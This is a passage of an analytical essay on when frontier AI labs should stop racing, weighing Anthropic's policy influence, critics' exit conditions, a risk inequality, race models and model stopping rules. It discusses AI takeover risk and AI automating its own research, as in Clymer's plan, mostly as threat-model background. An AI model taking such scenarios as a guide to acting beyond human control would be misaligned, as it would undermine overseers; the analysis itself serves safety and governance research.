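Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) shows that the first two principles were already in the FRONTIER Act when its sponsors introduced it. The SAFE draft came out within days of Amodei's essay, so its drafters had probably written most of it before they could read his five principles. Embedded evaluators are the best candidate for an idea that a frontier lab put on the agenda, because Amodei had advocated them since September and could make his own company go first. The drafters might instead have taken the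 idea from bank supervision, as he did.

The campaigners' position on state laws did better than Anthropic's. An early version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate to let states keep stronger rules. In October, Anthropic was circulating a proposal to do the opposite. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

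### How much the record supports the premise

A defender of Anthropic can cite two state laws that resemble its own policy, a seat at the White House and a bill that would do much of what Amodei wants. These are real achievements for a company that the same government was trying to exclude from its contracts. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic succeeded mainly when it asked for things it was already doing, and that it failed or asked for less when the government or Anthropic's own business stood to lose.

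The sceptic has the stronger case so far. Outsiders achieved at least as much on the laws as the labs did, and the clearest benefit of being at the frontier was access to a meeting that produced a voluntary accord. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the labs, because campaigners in the autumn relied on incidents and risk reports that the labs had disclosed, and money from frontier models can pay for campaigns. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The premise might look much stronger if Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act with Anthropic's help.

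Anthropic could turn the premise into an expiry condition with a few indicators. One is whether, by the end of 2027, any government has adopted a binding rule that Anthropic had publicly requested and that requires more than Anthropic already does. The date matters because Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without people in 2027, so influence that arrives in 2030 may be too late.

It also matters what Anthropic does when a stricter bill would cost it money. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, while Amodei wants liability to depend on fault. He may have good legal reasons. But if Anthropic repeatedly asked for weaker versions of safety rules, its influence on policy would be a reason against having the lab.

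The third indicator compares Anthropic's influence with that of groups without frontier models. Each year, an independent researcher could ask the legislative staff who drafted AI laws where each important provision came from. The premise would fail if those groups supplied as many provisions as Anthropic for two years in a row and staff said they would have listened to Anthropic just as closely if it were a year behind the frontier.

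The answers would be imperfect because staff may credit allies or forget a phone call, and a company can lobby against a provision in private while praising the bill in public. Several groups often request the same thing, as they did in California in July 2025, and the law might have passed without any one of them. An accident can also persuade more legislators than all the lobbying combined. Anthropic could help researchers by publishing its requests, with dates, before the bill's text appears, along with every amendment it asks for in private. That would make it much easier to show when a law passed without Anthropic's help, though it would still be hard to show that a law passed because of Anthropic.

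## Conditions proposed by critics and former staff

Several critics and former employees have proposed their own conditions for when a lab should stop. They would lose little or nothing if a lab stopped now, so they are freer than the labs to call for it. But they can't see much of the evidence, and no lab appears to have adopted any of their proposals.

### Saunders's exit strategy

In 2024, after leaving OpenAI, William Saunders published eight principles for people building AGI. He defines racing using two imaginary competitors, Alice and Bob. Alice is racing if she does something that would otherwise be bad for the world in order to improve her chance of beating Bob, and she thinks the benefit of her winning outweighs the harm. She can be racing even if Bob ignores her. By this definition, anyone at a leading Western lab who wishes AGI would come more slowly works for a company in a race.

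Saunders wants anyone in a race to write down when they would stop and to have a plan for stopping. He suggests two conditions. One is a lead so big that the lab doesn't need to go faster, and the other is a change in the lab or its rivals that makes the lab's victory less good for the world.

Both conditions follow from Saunders's definition. With a big lead, Alice doesn't need to do harm to win, and if she or Bob has changed, the world may no longer need her to win. But Alice also has to believe that the benefit outweighs the harm, and Saunders gives no condition for when that stops being true. He advises labs to weigh a rival's victory against the risks of racing, but doesn't say how much risk is too much. A lab could therefore keep racing however dangerous the technology became, as long as it led by two weeks and still trusted itself more than its rival.

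The second condition covers changes in the lab itself, which none of the labs' own conditions do. Careful founders might leave, or a share sale might change what the managers care about. The managers would have trouble noticing such changes themselves, so this condition needs an outside judge more than most.

Saunders's rule is that labs keep checking on their rivals. The scores of released models are enough to show a fairly close race among Western labs. For China, he wants better evidence than rough estimates of how quickly it could build data centres, and suggests involving people who track the construction. A lab that justifies its speed by pointing to China could publish who does this tracking and what they find.

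Saunders originally suggested that the benefits of a dangerous decision should perhaps be ten times the harms. A commenter objected by imagining an American project with an 8 percent chance of causing an AI takeover and a more reckless Chinese one with a 50 percent chance. The Chinese project is only about six times as dangerous, so the rule would stop the American one, even if that left only the Chinese one. Saunders dropped the tenfold margin and suggested something more like 95 percent confidence that the decision does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. This standard could fill the gap in his exit conditions, but few labs could honestly claim to meet it, because a lab's effect depends so much on what its rivals would do without it.

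Saunders's remedy, a shift of effort to reliability, would be harder for outsiders to check than a closure, because a lab could easily move its chips to other work on capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, its computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Growth in work on other models offset about 85 percent of the fall.

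### Clymer's plan for a careful lab

Unlike Saunders, Clymer (2025) includes a condition for a lab that has fallen too far behind to win. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, which is a few months from the frontier and whose only goal is to prevent AI, or people using it, from overthrowing democratic governments. Clymer assumes that AI could automate AI research within three years.

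Magma starts by building more capable models about as fast as it can, and doesn't let safety work slow it by more than about 5 percent. Clymer thinks that early models can't do extreme harm and that rivals wouldn't copy a slowdown, while stronger models bring money, chips and influence that Magma will need later. The case for speed weakens once AI makes AI software research more than about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems, because each advance then adds more danger and does less for safety. Clymer thinks Magma should probably slow down after that, but finds it hard to say when.

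Magma can end up in one of three ways: it hands its research over to AI at least as capable and trustworthy as its staff, joins a coordinated pause of more than about four months, or lets its rivals overtake it, which Clymer calls self-destruction. In an appendix, he says Magma should always choose the pause if one is plausible. If not, the choice depends mainly on its position. A lab among the leaders should aim for automated research, because it can keep getting chips and studying the latest models, and can still give up later. A lab that is likely to be decisively overtaken should give up its place and spend far more on safety while it still has some influence. If it is six months behind when the leader automates research, it may have only a few months left. Clymer holds these last two rules weakly.

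He hopes that giving up would also make Magma's warnings more credible, since officials might otherwise suspect a lagging company of trying to slow the leader down. A commenter doubts that a laggard would get much attention. The commenter sees perhaps a 15 percent chance that the other major actors would listen if OpenAI, which the commenter considered the leader, shut down and said its AI had done something extremely dangerous. Those actors would probably ignore Anthropic or xAI if either did the same. If the commenter is right, the labs with the best reason to give up would persuade the fewest people by doing it. Another commenter proposes that Magma spend all its remaining assets on safety instead of simply closing, which could help even if nobody followed its example.

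### Whether the labs have passed the threefold threshold

Clymer admits that his figure of "three times" is fairly arbitrary, but people can at least compare it with measurements once they decide whether it refers to researchers' labour or to the progress they make in software. Labour fits better, because he adds that overall AI progress would speed up by less, perhaps 1.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold gain in labour would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, so a threefold gain would give something close to Clymer's 1.5.

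The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively credits AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. AI's contribution alone would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. The table compares this evidence with each reading of Clymer's threshold.

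| Reading of the threshold | Evidence from Anthropic | Has Anthropic passed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' labour, three times | Cotra infers about ten times; staff informally report about twelve | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Software progress, three times | Cotra infers two to three times | Borderline |
| Overall progress, 1.5 times | METR's main estimate is about two times | Probably |

All of Cotra's figures depend on METR's estimate, so any error in it would affect them too. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

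Other evidence from 2026 mostly points the same way, with smaller numbers. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff quoted in *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much output with AI as without it. Redwood Research thought a fourfold increase very unlikely and guessed about 1.55 times. By July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had inferred a more than twofold gain from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were producing, although some of his colleagues disagreed.

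METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that doesn't depend on a lab's own figures. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covers one task, but it compares Fable 5 with another 2026 model, so the gain over 2024 systems is presumably larger.

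METR's August 2026 note *Q* provides the main evidence against a large speed-up. It found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic improvements, and called this somewhat puzzling. But labs keep many of their best improvements secret, so the public record could easily miss an acceleration inside them.

Anthropic had therefore probably passed Clymer's threshold by October 2026, at least if the threshold refers to labour. OpenAI reported in September that its research agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but it gave no figure for the overall speed-up and warned that progress would probably lag behind such figures.

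If Anthropic followed the plan, it would now have to decide whether a coordinated pause was plausible. It arguably was, since the leaders of all three labs had spoken favourably of slowing down together, and in that case a pause would take priority over everything else. If a pause wasn't plausible, a leading lab following the plan would proceed to automate its research. Anthropic is doing something close to this, except that Amodei wants pacing and rejects a halt.

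### What would make a lab worth endorsing

The forum post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* asks what would make a lab deserve support. Eli (the name another participant uses for the author) finds the arguments for catastrophe largely convincing, but doubts that they are enough to persuade other people that a worldwide moratorium is justified. In Eli's view, someone therefore has to find out how AI systems actually behave. For example, most models name the octopus when asked for their favourite animal in one word. To learn why, researchers would have to find the stage of training where this tendency appears, then rerun training from that point with changes.

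This argument supports a lab that trains models, but not necessarily one at the frontier. Eli weakly guesses that researchers could learn most of what they need from GPT-4-level models, for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If that is right, the research premise no longer justifies building anything stronger.

Most of Eli's requirements are about preparing to pause:

- Executives say in most interviews, and in almost all testimony to governments, that every company will have to pause if nobody can reliably control AI by the time it nears superintelligence.
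- The company tries to get other labs to say the same.
- It tells each new employee that it expects to pause one day and that their shares might then lose most of their value.
- A board whose members own no shares, and who understand the technology and its risks, decides when to pause.
- The leadership regularly publishes its current thinking on how to recognise dangerous capabilities, without being bound by it.

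Eli also asks for honesty, good judgment, a good safety record and security strong enough to keep other countries from stealing the models.

The board is the best part of this proposal because it gives the decision to people who wouldn't lose money by stopping. Neither OpenAI's Charter nor Anthropic's lead condition does this. But Eli doesn't say what the board should look for, and the published thinking on dangerous capabilities may change at any time.

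Eli deliberately doesn't ask a lab to promise that it would stop now if all the other leading developers agreed to. The right point to stop is a matter of judgment, because stronger models still have scientific value and, to a lesser extent, could help people. Eli also thinks that a company that constantly says it will probably have to pause does about as much for coordination as one that makes that promise.

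The first reason is good, and it means a lab could refuse the hunger strikers' demand in London and still sincerely want a pause later. The second is weaker because a rival deciding whether to stop needs to know what the others will do if it stops, and it can't learn that from "we will probably need to pause at some point."

One commenter guesses that every existing lab fails the whole list, except that Anthropic could argue for partial credit on a few items. Another wants evidence that a lab would put more than half its computing power and more than half its capabilities researchers into safety during a pause. A third thinks a company with a culture of building ever larger models would be a poor place for safety research during a pause.

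In the same discussion, a participant says that people who take a risk with everyone's lives should step aside if better people show up. This is close to a true expiry condition and resembles OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival. It has the same weakness, since it leaves open who decides which people are better.

### The case for closing now

*A frontier AI company should shut down* goes much further, calling for any one frontier company to close and announce that it is afraid of building something that kills everyone. The post argues that lawmakers could hardly ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed for this reason. It adds that other labs that say they would rather slow down might see that coordination was possible. It concedes that a closure probably wouldn't bring good regulation by itself.

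The post ends with questions for anyone who thinks a careful lab should close under some circumstances but not yet. Under what conditions should it close, how will people know when those conditions are met, and how do they know the lab will follow through? Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI partly answers the first question and leaves the other two open. The post calls for the lab to close now, so it doesn't need to answer them.

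Many who replied predict that a closure would achieve nothing. Some people would say the company had quit because it couldn't win. A less scrupulous rival might tell investors that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had closed in fear, and that its own new safety technique made it the one to back. These worries are reasonable, but complete indifference seems unlikely. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A whole company's closure would presumably reach more, though that would not guarantee a law.

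Others doubt that a company this large can close at all. Its employees might take it over, rivals might hire them, or the government might demand the models and chips for national security. Somebody less careful would then control the technology. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the staff threatened to leave, which shows how employees might react to a closure. One participant wrongly describes the dismissal as a failed attempt to shut the company down.

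The loss of safety research is a more serious objection, because it applies even if everyone takes the closure seriously. The post replies that companies' safety research isn't doing much to prevent a takeover, and that a lab could spend its whole budget on safety and coordination until the money ran out. It could study existing models and negotiate access to newer ones. This would keep most of the research going for a while, but rivals would have to grant access, and they might not want to help a company that had just called their products a threat to humanity.

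Some participants prefer milder versions, in which Anthropic would keep selling its current models but stop at the Mythos 5 generation, or improve those models without ever pretraining another. Either would be easier to check than Saunders's move to reliability, because a new pretraining run would clearly break it. Anthropic plans to start its next run in January, which would break both.

### A pledge among researchers

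Researchers could also stop without their employers' agreement. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, would have each researcher promise to stop advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal was inspired by biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

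A website would verify where each signer works and keep the names secret until the condition was met. Meanwhile it would publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests starting with a survey to find out which numbers people would accept.

The walkout happens only if every lab reaches N signers, so one reluctant lab can block it. In the proposal's example, 27 people have signed at one lab, 98 at another and 125 at a third. If N were 50, the first lab would block the walkout even though 250 people had signed. The suggested list has seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, where staff might face worse than dismissal. In the United States, foreign researchers on some visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

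Leaving out the reluctant labs would make the pledge easier to trigger but might let them take the lead. A commenter estimated in May that the labs they considered untrustworthy were 2 to 5 months behind. On that estimate, a year-long walkout would need xAI's staff to join, but a walkout of less than two months might not. N, K and the list of labs therefore have to be chosen together.

The July letter from lab employees is weak evidence of how many would sign a pledge because, as Mowshowitz points out, people could sign the letter even if they thought it was too early to act. To sign the pledge, they would have to decide what would make them act and commit to risking their jobs when it happens.

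A walkout will also matter less as AI does more of the research. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its researchers, but people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers who walked out in 2026 would probably have slowed their labs considerably, but a walkout in a few years might not.

### Resignations as personal expiry conditions

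An employee may have reason to resign, as Joseph Rotblat did, without that ending the case for having the lab. Saunders began to think about his principles while OpenAI was discussing its Preparedness Framework. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated Critical, the most dangerous level, and a senior executive wondered whether it might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. He credits OpenAI for making the promise, but the chief executive still had the final say.

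The board crisis of November 2023 then led Saunders to lose trust in both the old board's ability to govern and the leadership's good faith. He resigned and intended to leave quietly until he saw the exit terms, under which he could lose his vested shares if he criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo these agreements after they became public.

He now lists warning signs for others, such as managers keeping important information from staff or bad decisions that nobody corrects. He thinks leaving is the safest default when these signs appear. He doesn't blame people who think it through and stay, but suggests they keep in mind how good the prospects of a pause would have to be before they quit to support one. That threshold would be a personal, numerical expiry condition, though he doesn't propose a number.

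Coxon's reasons were closer to the founding justification. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Coxon asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

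Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. If so, worry alone doesn't make people leave, and an employee who waits to feel frightened enough to go may get used to the fear. Neither Saunders nor Coxon appears to have published his conditions for leaving beforehand, so colleagues who stayed can learn why they left but can't check whether the two men followed a rule set in advance or acted on a feeling.

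### The same six questions for the critics

| Proposal | Which premise? | What threshold? | Who judges, on what evidence? | When is the review? | What follows? | Who may change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders's exit strategy | The lab must race, and its victory is better for the world | A "big enough" lead, or a change in either side | The lab, on accurate intelligence about rivals | Constantly, with no date | The lab works on reliability | No rule |
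| Clymer's plan | Speed does more good than harm | AI software research about three times as fast | The lab; no measure specified | No date | Automated research, a joint pause or giving up | The lab |
| Eli's requirements | The lab is careful enough to deserve support | None fixed | A board without shares; no list of evidence | No date | The lab pauses and asks for a global pause | No rule |
| Closing now | The lab's presence does more good than its closure | None | Nobody | None | The lab closes, or spends everything on safety | No rule |
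| Conditional pledge | Nobody can slow the race | N signers at every lab; N not set | A website that counts verified employees | A running count | Signers stop for K months; K not set | Each signer may withdraw |
| Resignation | The employee's lab is responsible | None published beforehand | The employee | None | The employee leaves | The employee |

The critics' proposals are about as weak as the labs' on dates and on who may change the wording. Saunders, Clymer and the pledge's proposer can fairly say they offered drafts for others to improve, while a lab asks people to rely on its published policy. They also had less information than the labs, but that explains only some of the gaps. Clymer chose his threefold figure without a lab's confidential data, more than a year before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. The figure may be wrong, but anyone who disagrees can propose another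 and explain why.

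## How to write a condition that can be tested

A lab could put numbers on its whole founding justification, as Clymer did for the speed of research. The simplest approach is to compare the risk of catastrophe that the lab removes with the risk that it adds. By this reckoning, the lab has good reason to stay at the frontier as long as

p(R − r) + s + g > a × h

All the risks are in percentage points. The "decisive" system is the one whose safety settles whether a catastrophe happens.

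| Input | Meaning | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that this lab builds the decisive system | Partly, from computing power, test results and forecasts |
| R | The risk if the lab's replacement builds it | No; outsiders can compare safeguards, but can't turn the comparison into a probability |
| r | The risk if this lab builds it | No, for the same reason |
| s | The risk the lab removes because rivals copy its safety practices | Partly, from the dates when rivals adopted them |
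| g | The risk the lab removes through its influence on policy | Partly, from records of who asked for which rule |
| a | The number of months by which the lab brings dangerous AI forward | Partly, from release dates, but people dispute what would have happened without the lab |
| h | The risk that each of those months adds | No; it depends on what people would have done with the time |

Suppose a lab has few rivals and a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system. The risk is 15 percent if the lab builds it and 20 percent if its replacement does. The next table shows the balance for this lab, and for the same lab after many new rivals arrive. The numbers are illustrative.

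| | Few rivals | Many rivals, lab adds 1.5 months of speed | Many rivals, lab adds 3 months of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(R − r) | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 |
| s | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| g | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a × h | 3 × 0.4 = 1.20 | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.20 |
| Balance | +0.85 | +0.35 | −0.25 |

The new rivals make the lab less likely to build the decisive system, and they reduce its influence on companies and governments. Whether the lab should stay then depends on how much it still speeds up the field. The benefits and harms of staying are equal if it speeds up the field by about 2.4 months (0.95 ÷ 0.4).

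With ten labs at work, *a* could fall, because another lab would soon discover most of what any one of them discovers. But if each additional lab makes the others race harder, as in Gan's model, *a* could stay at three months or even rise. A lab therefore can't use a count of its rivals alone as its expiry condition, and also needs to estimate its own effect on the pace.

The inputs that nobody can measure matter at least as much. In the case with few rivals, an estimate that the lab is five points safer than its replacement gives a balance of +0.85, while an estimate of one point gives −0.15, and no available evidence could settle which estimate is right. Drafters can partly get around this by setting thresholds only for measurable inputs. The lab can publish its values for the rest in advance, so that critics can say which number they reject.

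The inequality is crude. It ignores the benefits of AI and compares staying at the frontier only with leaving it, although a lab could also follow closely behind. It also treats the inputs as independent, but if rivals copy the lab's practices, its likely replacement becomes safer too, so a rise in s should come with a fall in R.

### Why a long lead and a short lead both weaken the case

A lab with a very long lead has little reason to hurry. In the inequality, training its next model early barely raises p, but each month of extra speed still adds h to the risk.

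A very short lead affects r instead. A careful lab is safer partly because it intends to spend time on safety before going further, and a short lead doesn't leave enough time for that. Suppose the lab's whole five-point advantage comes from six months of safety work and shrinks in proportion to the time available. With the other numbers from the case with few rivals, a six-month lead gives a balance of +0.85, a three-month lead about +0.2, and a one-month lead about −0.2. The balance turns negative when the lead falls below roughly two months.

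This probably overstates the effect, because some kinds of care take little time, such as choosing a safer design from the start or refusing a dangerous customer. But the more a lab's case rests on using its lead for safety, as Anthropic's strategy does according to CA23, the more a short lead weakens that case.

### What a model of a race implies about the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gets a similar result about leads from a more formal model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

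A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent with a lead of 0.3 and zero with a lead of 1 or more.

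More teams make a close finish more likely, which makes a disaster more likely. If μ is 1, skill matters no more than cutting corners, and at an enmity of 1 the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five. If skill matters ten times as much as cutting corners, the chance is about 10 percent with two teams and 22 percent with five.

The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

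Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason to be suspicious of any plan to improve a race by joining it. But in their model no team is more careful by nature, and two teams in the same position behave identically. This amounts to assuming that R equals r, which a careful lab disputes. The model also doesn't represent time, so it can't show how much a new team speeds up the race.

### Finding the assumption that carries the weight

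Military planners have had to deal with the same practical problem of noticing when the reason for a plan has gone. The research institute RAND developed a method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's plans still assumed a Soviet enemy. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
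2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period, and how.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption hold or make it fail.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it. In the case with few rivals, the lab can lose all its policy influence and still have a balance of +0.35, or lose its influence on rivals and still have +0.55. If its replacement would be equally careful, the balance falls to −0.40. The load-bearing assumption is therefore that the lab is more careful than its replacement would be, and this assumption most needs monitoring.

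Organisations often stop checking the assumptions behind their plans. According to Dewar, the assumptions behind a successful plan can become so habitual in a company that nobody is allowed to challenge them, because everyone accepts them. This is especially likely in a lab that hires people who already believe its founding justification.

Dewar and colleagues give an example of good signposts from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic, which made sense only if gas prices held up. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of its oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worked out what sort of Soviet reform might end the agreement and named people whose rise would suggest it was coming, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev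 brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

A lab could similarly name the acts that would show a rival becoming careful, such as delaying a profitable model for three months when no accident or legal order forced it to. One such act wouldn't be enough. Dewar and colleagues make this point about the United Nations, which doesn't become the world's policeman by stepping into one conflict, or even several. Somebody has to decide beforehand how many instances are enough. Dewar and colleagues also suggest that people outside the organisation may be better placed to watch some signposts.

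Most organisations take shaping actions to keep their assumptions true, but a careful lab should want its load-bearing assumption to fail, because a world of equally careful rivals is safer. Anthropic's race to the top is a shaping action aimed at making that assumption fail. If it worked completely, R would fall to r and Anthropic would have removed the main reason for its place at the frontier, so it would be sensible to plan for that success.

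RAND's method has been in use for a long time, but there is little evidence that it works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can show in the short term whether a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

### Limits set in advance

Even a well-drafted condition works only if people follow it when they would rather not. People tend to keep investing in a failing course of action, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In 1992 Simonson and Staw compared six ways of reducing it. Participants made an investment decision, learned that it was going badly, and decided how much more to invest.

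*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarises the results. People invested less in the failing choice if they had set minimum targets and knew that missing them would mean a change of policy. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did telling people that others would evaluate how they reached their decision. A detailed list of advantages and disadvantages didn't help. People who expected others to judge them on the results of their first decision, which is roughly a chief executive's position, became more committed to it.

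Later work with executives was less encouraging about limits that people set for themselves. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior managers to decide whether to continue with a failing new product. Neither stopping rules that the managers wrote themselves nor better information did much to reduce their bias toward continuing. A rule fixed for them in advance worked much better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but neither removed the bias completely.

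Other studies support using fresh judges. In *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024) had students try to find a target share of the letter "a" in a text. Those who failed then said how they would divide two more minutes between the old target and a new task. Students who had set their own target planned to give it 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 51 percent for students who took over somebody else's failed target. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones.

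A stopping rule can also backfire when the result is close to the threshold. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, asked business students whether to continue with a product that had reached a 23.75 percent market share. Of those told about a 25 percent minimum, 73 percent chose to continue, compared with 51 percent of those given no minimum. Liang argues that the minimum became a goal in itself, and one that looked within reach. The effect also appeared among newcomers who had no responsibility for the launch. A lab that narrowly crosses a limit might similarly persuade itself that it has almost complied.

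This research is shakier than it looks in management textbooks. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Simonson and Staw's study, which failed. That attempt tested only the two kinds of accountability, so nobody seems to have tried to replicate the result for minimum targets directly. The basic effect is also uncertain. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's original 1976 experiment.

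The comparison with a lab is also loose. The participants had to abandon something that was visibly failing, whereas a lab's founding justification could expire during the lab's most profitable year, when the pressure to continue would presumably be greater. Drafters still lose little by following the advice. Someone outside the lab should choose the threshold, people who didn't found the lab should judge whether it has been met, and narrowly missing it should count as missing it.

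### Three model conditions

The three conditions below use the illustrative numbers from the inequality, which a real lab would have to replace with its own. The same panel judges all three conditions. Its five members hold no financial interest in any AI company, and each serves a single three-year term. An earlier group of outsiders chooses the thresholds, so that nobody judges a threshold they wrote.

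| Question | Lead | Rivals | Policy leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which premise does it test? | The lab must hurry to stay in front, and its lead gives it time for safety work | The lab is likely enough to build the decisive system to justify the speed it adds | Building frontier models gives the lab influence on policy that it wouldn't otherwise have |
| What threshold? | The nearest rival is more than 12 months behind, or less than 2, at two reviews in a row | At two reviews in a row, p is 10 percent or less and a is more than 2.4 months | By the end of 2027, no government has adopted a binding rule that the lab publicly requested and that requires more than it already does |
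| Who judges, on what evidence? | The panel, by running the same secret tests on every lab's best model. If a rival refuses, the panel assumes its best unreleased model is three months ahead of its released one | The panel, on computing power, test results, release dates and estimates from ten outside forecasters | The panel, on a dated public list of the lab's requests and interviews with legislative staff |
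| When is the review? | Every March and September | Every March and September | January 2028, then every January |
| What follows? | Above 12 months, the lab starts no more capable training run until it meets a safety standard it published beforehand, or its lead falls to six months. Below 2 months, it trains nothing more capable than its rivals' best released model until the panel finds that leading would give it at least 2 months for safety work | Within 90 days, the lab stops training more capable models and moves those staff to safety work. It may resume if the panel finds that a newcomer has reached the frontier without basic safeguards | The lab sets g to zero and publishes a new balance within 60 days. If the panel finds that the balance is negative, the lab stops as under the rivals condition |
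| Who may change it? | The board, with the panel's consent and 60 days' public notice, and never during a review | The same | The same |

The lead condition has an upper and a lower limit because a lead can be too long or too short. Anthropic's lead condition covers only a lead that is too long and doesn't give a number of months. The lower limit is more controversial because it requires a careful lab to stop competing for first place when the race is closest. In the example, that is also when being first does the least good. A lab that disagrees can publish the numbers behind a different limit.

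CA23 estimates that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, in which case the lower limit would apply to Anthropic almost immediately. If every leading lab adopted the limit while leads were this short, none of them would train anything beyond the best released model, and frontier capabilities would stop advancing even without an agreement between labs. A single lab that didn't adopt the limit could still pull ahead, so it is a weak substitute for a law.

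The rivals condition uses the lab's chance of building the decisive system instead of the number of rivals, because five strong competitors can matter more than twenty weak ones. Estimating *a* is the hardest part. The panel could start with the time between the lab first showing an ability and a rival matching it. The true figure is higher if the rival copied the lab or raced to catch up, and lower if the lab's staff and chips would otherwise have gone to the rival. Ten forecasters could easily disagree by several months, so the panel should publish the spread of their estimates and use the median.

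Karnofsky's argument against rigid rules raises the danger that a condition could remove a careful lab just before a reckless one arrives. The exception for a newcomer addresses this danger only if the lab can resume training models. Its staff could do so after a year of safety research, but the lab might be well behind by then.

The policy condition has a milder consequence because the justification in the example doesn't depend on policy influence. Without that influence, the lab with few rivals still has a positive balance. The balance for the lab with many rivals that adds 1.5 months of speed drops to +0.10, which leaves little room for other losses. The condition uses only one of the indicators for policy influence, and a lab could add the survey of legislative staff once somebody has tried it.

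### Gaming, secrecy, antitrust law and investors

A lab that wants to continue can try to influence the measurements. It might finish a strong model in February but call it complete in April, so that the March review finds a lead of less than 12 months. It could also shorten a long lead by licensing its methods to a rival, which would satisfy the condition and make the world more dangerous. A careless rival that wants the lab to stop would gain by exaggerating its own abilities, since this lowers the lab's apparent lead and its apparent chance of building the decisive system.

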